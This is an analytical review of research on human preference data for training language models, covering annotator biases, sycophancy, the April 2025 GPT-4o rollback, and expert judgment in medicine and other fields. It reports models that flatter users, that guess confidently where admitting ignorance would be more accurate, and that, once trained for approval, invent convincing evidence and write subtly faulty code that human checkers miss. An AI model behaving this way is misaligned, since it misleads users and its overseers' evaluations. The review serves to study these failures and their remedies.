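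*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that people's separate ratings of two answers disagreed with direct comparisons of the same answers 58% of the time. The figure is high partly because ties were allowed, so two equal ratings conflicted with any preference. The conflicts also tended to involve answers that people saw as close in quality. Ties don't explain every conflict, though, because people sometimes gave the more detailed answer a higher rating but chose the more accurate one when they saw both.

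The choice of test also affected which training method looked better. When people judged by comparing, the system trained on comparisons led an untuned model by 11.2 points, and the system trained on ratings led it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained system led by 4 points and the rating-trained system by 5. Whitfill and Slocum's payment-trained model had a similar advantage when they tested it on payments.

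### Payments from rich and poor annotators

Money raises a further problem when a developer combines several people's judgments. Suppose a rich and a poor annotator both consider a medical correction 50 times as important as a better style. The rich one offers $500 for the correction and $10 for the style, and the poor one offers $50 and $1. If the developer averages the raw amounts, the rich annotator's priorities count ten times as much as the poor one's.

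Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, which makes these two annotators identical. It would also make two equally rich people identical if one cared ten times as much about every improvement. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a person's values by a constant does not change which model that person prefers. But the constants also determine how much each person counts relative to others, and the theorem does not show which constants to use. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. This is reasonable for spelling mistakes, but avoiding a lethal dose may be worth more to a poor annotator than everything they own.

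For some of their data, Whitfill and Slocum replaced money with a reference improvement worth 1 and asked annotators to value other improvements relative to it. This removes the effect of wealth, but the numbers then depend on how each annotator feels about the reference. If the reference were a corrected spelling mistake, an annotator who hates spelling mistakes would appear to care less than others about lethal doses.

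## Whether the answers people prefer are true and good for them

Annotators usually have limited time and often know little about the subject, so a comparison records which answer looked better to them. Training then pushes the model toward answers that look even better. Payments and grades can show how much a difference between answers matters, but only if the annotator has noticed it. For example, an annotator who misses a lethal dose in an answer will offer no money to correct it.

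Suppose annotators catch 60% of errors and reject the answers that contain them. They approve 90% of the answers in which they catch nothing, and they approve an honest "I don't know" 30% of the time. A confident wrong answer escapes detection 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% approval and beats the honest one. If a model's guess has a chance p of being right, its expected approval is:

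0.9p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.54p

This is above 30% even when p is zero, so a model trained on these approvals learns never to answer "I don't know". A guess that is certain to be wrong would do worse than "I don't know" only if annotators caught more than two-thirds of errors. Even if they caught every error, guessing would win more approval whenever the model had more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

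The 60% catch rate can also fall during training. Suppose half of the wrong answers contain obvious errors, which annotators catch 90% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which they catch 30% of the time. Annotators then approve 9% of the obviously wrong answers and 63% of the subtly wrong ones. Training therefore shifts the model towards subtle errors, and the catch rate drops towards 30% even though the annotators are as careful as before.

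### Confident wording

Annotators seem to dislike refusals more than factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group score 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error. Factual errors also lowered it, but much less.

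The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Annotators missed some factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

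Asking annotators to judge accuracy separately may not solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to different prompts. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts in absolute terms. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted which answer annotators chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being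 chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also tended to prefer truthful answers to untruthful ones.

They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on this data. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared the reward model's scores for an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because they had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 according to a similar reward model.

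People who compared the sycophantic answers with corrections that included an explanation usually chose the corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging flattery aimed at someone else, since they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

Using the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. In another test, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so annotators' preferences can explain only part of it.

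*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate sycophancy from justified agreement. It uses an AI grader to measure how much the answers in three human datasets agree with the user, and to judge whether each of the user's claims is valid.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
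| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The gaps were small, and often largest where the user was right. The exceptions varied by dataset. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

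But even a small preference can matter after training. Leaving out ties, HH-RLHF's annotators chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If two answers differed only in agreeableness and the starting model gave them equally often, the ideal trained model with β at 0.1 would give the more agreeable one about 35 times as often as the other. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives a ratio of less than three. Real answers differ in many ways, so these ratios are not predictions of how a model will behave.

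### Length and formatting

Visitors to public leaderboards seem to like long, well-formatted answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Longer answers may contain more of what voters wanted, so this result does not show that length misled anyone. Among the ten models whose benchmark progress the project tracked, those that had improved more also tended to get higher human ratings.

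The team behind Chatbot Arena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting in 2024. The order changed, but the analysis could not determine whether style had biased the voters or was a sign of quality. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, extended the method to 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a leaderboard backed by the French government. They estimated the effects of several features together, allowing for which model wrote each answer:

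| Feature (one standard deviation more than the rival answer) | Increase in odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small for a single vote, but they add up in a ranking. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from third place to 24th, and the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted rankings measured ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, since removing the effect of length may also remove credit for a complete answer.

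### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers then asked people to judge the model's output from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

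| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Score from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Score from a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

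The answers themselves were barely more accurate than before. On the story questions, readers also became more likely to say they were 100% sure of a wrong answer. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for false conclusions. Their faulty programs were harder to read but sometimes passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they were not putting in less effort.

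*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious flaws in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward models were not given the stories. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not check it, training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments sounded.

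Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of chance, to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The code for that model had also cut off about a third of the problems.

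The original figures still show that people under time pressure can become much worse at spotting a model's errors after the model has been trained for approval. But the figures are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and the reward model have the facts. The danger of this effect is greater for questions that neither of them can answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

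On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Its account does not include a test isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

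Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It went with the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

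A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer is the person it flatters, whereas an annotator usually compares answers written to someone else. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but they are less sure about annotators' feedback. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against training on users' immediate approval than against preference data in general.

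### Whether people prefer flattering advice

In conversations about their own lives, people tend to prefer an AI that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality.

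Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers addressed this with two further experiments based on Reddit disputes in which readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, but participants were only imagining themselves in the dispute. All three experiments measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

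Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for effects that build up over time. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful, but were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference in satisfaction is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

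In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The sycophantic AI may be a good choice for someone who wants comfort, and *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes accounts from users who found ChatGPT's validation therapeutic. But a developer would be wrong to conclude from the 55% that the sycophantic AI gives better advice.

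Other experiments found a weaker preference for flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money with a stranger. An ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for whatever the person was already inclined to do, but it still improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. People found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

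These results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues compared sycophantic AI with neutral or critical AI. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an even more flattering one, and they suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as people want.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the model with three different sets of special instructions and with none. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model was 82% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and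 less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the one with no special instructions.

The policy topics had no agreed answer and the accuracy figures came from a separate test, so the participants weren't choosing falsehoods. The emails also didn't differ significantly in final quality. But a developer who trained on these ratings would have a reason to avoid the instructions that made the model more accurate, and little reason to make it more sycophantic than it already was.

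A model can also mislead people without flattering them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find a hidden rule about numbers. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule. The chatbot tended to give examples that matched people's current guesses, so they grew more certain without learning whether they were right.

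People who recognise sycophancy do not always distrust it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They judged the chatbots to be both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human advisers, but the advice did not affect their donations. Some people do object to constant agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), ten participants complained about the weak arguments of an assistant that agreed too readily.

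### Remedies and the evidence for them

Defenders of preference data can reply that these problems come from hasty, uninformed judgments, which developers can improve. The best evidence for this reply concerns facts that someone can look up. For example, Skywork's annotators improved its reward model far more when they had a search engine, guidance and AI help. The repaired story experiment also supports this reply, although its judge was a reward model, not a person. But a search engine is less useful to an annotator judging advice on whether to apologise to a brother.

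AI systems can help annotators by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or debating each other. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which AI critics helped catch bugs and debates led to more truthful answers. They add that most of this research has not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training for approval would favour.

AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose rubric emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with a rubric that played those values down. The researchers had selected these values because they were likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

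Asking people to rate an answer later might catch advice that feels good but turns out badly, though repeating the same question may not be enough. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, and the harm appeared only when the researchers asked about the rest of their social lives. A developer would need to ask how the advice turned out, rather than about the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues measured such outcomes but did not train a model on them, so their study cannot show whether that would help.

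Developers can also correct for biases they know about. In the example at the start of this section, a guess that is as likely to be right as wrong earns 63% approval. A developer who wanted the model to admit ignorance whenever its guess was more likely wrong than right would have to score "I don't know" as if 63% of annotators approved it, instead of the actual 30%. To calculate that figure, the developer has to know what share of errors annotators miss, and has to measure that share again as training changes the errors the model makes.

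Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction, adding a user's request for truthfulness to the Claude 2 reward model's input before it scored each answer. The model then picked less sycophantic answers, but it still did much worse than a perfect judge would have.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, built reward models that took length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as inputs separate from the text. These models predicted annotators' choices in HH-RLHF better than models that used the text alone, but the study did not test whether the answers the models scored highly were true. A model can predict choices better by reproducing annotators' biases more closely. A developer could use the separate length input to reduce the weight on length, though the model can still infer length from the text.

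Changing how people judge may prevent some biases from entering the data. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. But the answers were short and differed in length by a median of three tokens, so annotators had little extra length to favour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

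All these corrections can lower a model's ratings, as the accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini showed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

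## Whether general preference data meets the trust requirements of particular fields

Professionals have duties that don't depend on whether anyone likes the result. A doctor should send a patient with signs of a heart attack to hospital, even if the patient only asked for a breathing exercise. A duty like this creates a trust requirement, a property that people in a field must be able to rely on even when they dislike the answer. Removing sycophancy would help a model meet some of these requirements, but the model could still give the wrong dose or reveal a client's secret.

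### What ordinary comparisons leave out

Suppose a developer uses general-purpose comparisons, such as those in HH-RLHF, to train assistants for a clinic, a law firm and a lender. The clinic's assistant must be accurate about treatments and recognise when someone needs a doctor. The law firm's assistant must keep clients' information confidential, and the lender's assistant must not treat applicants differently because of their race or sex.

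Nobody asked the annotators for HH-RLHF to check whether replies gave correct drug doses or kept confidences. Asking them would help with confidences, but most annotators don't know whether the right dose of a drug is 5 mg or 50 mg. They also judged replies without knowing where the model would be used. The same reply giving out a woman's phone number can be helpful at her company's switchboard and a breach of confidence at her divorce lawyer's office.

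Critical cases are also rare. If one prompt in 5,000 involves someone else's confidential information, a dataset of 160,000 comparisons contains about 32 of them. A comparison helps train a model in confidentiality only if one reply protects the information and the other reveals it. If that happens a quarter of the time, the developer has about eight useful comparisons.

Better models can make the shortage worse because they seldom write bad replies. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied values from Anthropic's constitution but left out rules against extreme risks, partly because models refused to write answers that broke those rules.

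Raters often can't detect discrimination from a single preference comparison. A polite letter refusing a loan looks the same whoever receives it, and the problem shows only when someone compares the decisions on many applicants with similar finances.

### Limits and trade-offs

A professional duty usually limits what someone may do to please a client. A reward model gives each reply one score, so a breach of duty only lowers the total. If extra helpfulness adds 3 to a reply's score and a privacy breach subtracts 2, the helpful reply that breaches privacy scores 1 higher than the safe one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. The ideal trained model then gives the reply that breaches privacy about 22,000 times as often as the safe one.

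Annotators can't show how serious a breach is, because the fitted penalty depends only on how often they reject replies that contain it. Even if they rejected the reply with the breach 99% of the time when both replies were equally helpful, the penalty would be about 4.6 in log-odds, and several gains in helpfulness could together outweigh it.

A developer could set the penalty by hand at 1,000, which would work as a limit if the reward model always recognised a breach. Real duties also have exceptions. In many places, a lawyer may break a confidence to prevent a death, but not to please the client. A developer can't learn these exceptions from how often annotators prefer helpful replies.

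### Five tests of a model trained on HH-RLHF

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested how training on general-purpose comparisons affects five kinds of trustworthiness. They used Llama-7B and the 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter Pythia models. Using about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, they first fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen replies. They then trained one copy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and another with DPO. They tested the models before any of this training, after fine-tuning, and after PPO or DPO.

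| Test | Task | Average change by the end | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw toxic text | Negligible | Slight rise in fine-tuning, slight fall in PPO and DPO |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agrees with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement up 150% | Fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Say whether 983 wrong actions are morally wrong | Errors down 31% | Fine-tuning, then PPO and DPO |
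| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | Accuracy down 25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details after an instruction to keep them private, in 1,800 prompts | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |

The average error rate on ethics fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% to over 80%.

Li and colleagues attribute the toxicity result to the training data. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Imitating the chosen replies therefore taught the models some toxic language, while comparing them with the rejected ones taught the models to avoid more toxic language.

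The privacy test has less to do with a lawyer's duty of confidentiality than its name suggests. In the paper's example, the model is told that phone numbers are private. The user then lists four people's numbers and asks for one of them, and the model gives it. This exposes nobody, because the user had just typed that number. The test measures whether the model prioritizes an instruction to withhold something over a direct request for it, which a law firm's assistant would also have to do.

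### Whether the comparisons caused the changes

Fine-tuning, which uses only the chosen replies, caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness. A language model wrote those replies, so the fine-tuned models may have picked up its habits regardless of what the annotators preferred. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning another copy on the rejected replies, which Li and colleagues did not do. If agreement with stereotypes rose just as much in that copy, annotators' preferences would not explain the increase.

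A tendency to answer yes may also explain both the ethics and stereotype results. Both prompts ended with the words "Between Yes and No, I choose". In the ethics test, every action was wrong, so "yes, it is wrong" was always correct. In the stereotype test, every statement was biased, so "yes, I agree" always counted against the model. A model that learned to answer yes to everything would get a perfect score for ethics and the worst possible score for bias.

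The figures fit a shift of this kind. If the models answered "yes" whenever they didn't answer "no", they said yes to 43% of the ethics questions before training and about 61% afterwards. Their yes answers to stereotypes rose by more than twice as much, so a uniform shift can't explain everything. Even so, the ethics result is weak evidence that the models became better at recognising wrongdoing. To show that, the test would also need to include harmless actions, because a model that called 61% of both harmful and harmless actions wrong would be no better than chance at telling them apart.

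The researchers took each model's most confident answer, which may have enlarged the shift. A model that leaned 55–45 towards "no" on every statement before training and 55–45 towards "yes" afterwards would go from 0% agreement to 100%.

Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. This is a reasonable explanation of the stereotype result, but that tendency would still be a serious fault in a lender's assistant. If the explanation is right, part of the improvement in ethics also came from the tendency to agree.

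The truthfulness result is hard to interpret because models this small may be getting the answer format wrong as well as the facts. The researchers asked the models to repeat the correct option, and in one printed example the model gives the right option's number followed by a statement that contradicts it. Still, truthfulness fell in all four models, with both PPO and DPO.

### Tracing a change to training examples

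Li and colleagues also tried to find out which comparisons were responsible. Retraining a model without each comparison in turn would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect with influence functions. These ask how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of training loss)

A gradient shows how the loss responds to small changes in each of the model's weights, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. H is too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers approximated it. Their test examples paired the model's answers from before and after a training stage. A comparison gets a positive contribution score if counting it more heavily in training would push the model further towards its later answers. For PPO, they traced the effect through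 the reward model.

The researchers divided each score by the largest one and averaged the results, so every average falls between −1 and 1. For Llama-7B, the average contribution to the stereotype result was 0.115 in fine-tuning, 0.044 in PPO and 0.027 in DPO. For privacy, the averages at the same stages were 0.042, 0.060 and 0.074. Both sets of averages were higher at the stages where the corresponding problem mainly appeared.

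The match is encouraging but weak. Because of the division, one extreme example can shrink an average, so 0.115 and 0.027 may differ for reasons unrelated to how much the data contributed. The researchers also defend the approximation by saying that the losses are convex (they curve upwards everywhere), but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights.

They then picked comparisons that looked harmful and checked their scores. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and a reply says that some stereotypes are well-founded. The scores were mostly as expected, and the researchers suggest that developers could use this method to remove damaging examples. Testing this would mean removing those examples, retraining the model and checking whether it agreed with fewer stereotypes.

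### Evidence from larger and newer models

Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, because earlier research had found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy. But that finding doesn't show how a larger model responds to the same training. A larger model might be better at learning when "yes" is the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues ran the closest later test, though it didn't repeat the earlier experiment. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving useful medical information and being considerate towards third parties, and tried to train each of four models on one value at a time. The models came from the Olmo-3 and Qwen-3 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. An AI judge searched 334,610 comparisons from six public datasets, including HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one reply clearly followed a value better.

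The researchers assembled 4,000 comparisons for each of 49 values and dropped the other 17 because public data contained too few. The judge found 275,377 comparisons relevant to at least one value, more than the 264,000 needed for 66 sets of 4,000, but these were concentrated on some values and scarce for others. The researchers chose the threshold of 4,000, and a lower one would have kept more values, with less data for each.

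This is direct evidence that general preference data covers values unevenly, even values on a list written for a general assistant. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because the AI judge decided which reply followed each value. Annotators may have chosen the other reply.

### Physicians as judges

If ordinary annotators can't recognise a wrong dose, developers can ask physicians. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers that involved 262 physicians. Physicians wrote rubrics for the test's conversations, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

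To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 common criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 cases. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of the cases, but they answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree on about 65%. In HealthBench's own analysis, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and the AI grader.

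Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals, which was more than average. They did so even though the duty to refer is one of the clearest trust requirements in medicine and they only had to judge whether an answer met a written criterion.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from missing information. For some prompts, a separate group decision by physicians had recorded whether the question left anything uncertain:

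| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical questions without a settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine has not settled. They have more trouble agreeing when they don't know the patient's age or what the patient meant. A developer can reduce this disagreement by writing more detailed cases, but only partly, since the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation in their judgments.

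No physician judged the same case twice, so slips may account for much of the remaining disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had classed as atypical, a borderline category, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Errors that a rubric does not list

A clinician's duty of accuracy covers every statement in an answer, but a rubric covers only the facts that someone thought of in advance. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how rubrics handle this gap by inserting one error at a time into otherwise unchanged medical answers. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. They scored the original and altered answers against the rubrics from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks.

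The score often stayed the same. In one case, an answer with a dose 100 times too high scored about as well as the safe original. The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact in question and worst when the error was an addition nobody had expected.

Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they said the error would change a diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs, barely more than the 68% expected if each had said yes to a random 80% of pairs. The reviews are therefore good evidence that most of the errors mattered, but they don't reliably show which ones.

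Farrow and colleagues separately tested 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions, measuring how often the correct answer scored higher and counting a tie as half. With highly specific rubrics, the result on the hardest pairs was 0.79, where 0.5 means no discrimination. After they removed the criteria that checked particular facts, it fell to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. General criteria such as relevance and completeness did little to separate true answers from false ones.

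Criteria aimed at known kinds of error caught more of those errors, as did checking claims against retrieved documents, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Missed errors affect training as well as testing because developers increasingly use rubric scores as rewards, and a reward that is the same with or without a dangerous dose does not train a model to avoid it.

A rubric that adds up points also allows the trade-off described earlier. An answer that meets six criteria worth 5 points each but incurs a 10-point penalty scores 20, while a safe answer that meets only three of the six criteria scores 15.

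### When experts disagree with each other

Medicine at least has facts that can be checked. Expert judgments in some other fields depend more on taste and forecasts, and those experts may give a developer much less to train on.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. The experts worked in language research or information technology and scored qualities such as technical validity and market size. One method edited the model's weights using a few of an expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. When the researchers added the criteria each expert claimed to use, the match with the expert's scores got worse for seven of the nine, stayed the same for one and improved for one, though they had expected the criteria to help.

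The researchers suggest that experts can't fully put their judgment into words. Another possible explanation, which they also note, is that the criteria are partly rationalisations, because the experts wrote them down after scoring the proposals. The model also reproduced the experts' scores poorly. Averaged across experts and stages of editing, it matched only 4% of their scores for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better even on a ten-point scale, so the model's scores were probably consistently too high or too low. Comparing proposals instead of scoring them would have avoided that problem.

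About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, and a one-point change may not affect how an expert ranks the proposals.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for ways to get more consistent judgments from experts. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each one. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

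| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those given with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone didn't bring the two pairs closer together. Only the 65 strongly confident preferences, out of 353, showed an improvement, from 59% to 68%, and with so few it could be chance. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 confident comparisons in which the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of them. A stricter method, which requires one other person to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the comparisons. In August 2026, the best AI model they tested matched 60%, and most of the others were close to chance.

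Filtering out the cases that divide experts makes sense for a benchmark, but a clinic's assistant has to respond to an ambiguous emergency even if physicians would disagree about it.

The discussions also showed why the researchers disagreed. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different predictions, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Better information can correct a misreading, but it won't settle how much novelty should count.

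Baig and colleagues recommend giving experts questions from their own narrow area. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, so they could easily have missed an effect.

### Separate reward models and fixed rules

A field could have its own reward model. A hospital, for instance, could train one on clinicians' judgments of safety and use a general one to judge tone and clarity. Li and colleagues note that developers have tried related approaches, such as using several rule-based reward models and adding safety labels to private datasets.

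Separate models for helpfulness and safety help only if the developer combines their scores in a way that enforces a limit. If the developer adds the scores, helpfulness can still outweigh a breach. The developer could instead reject any reply whose safety score falls below a threshold, then rank the rest by helpfulness.

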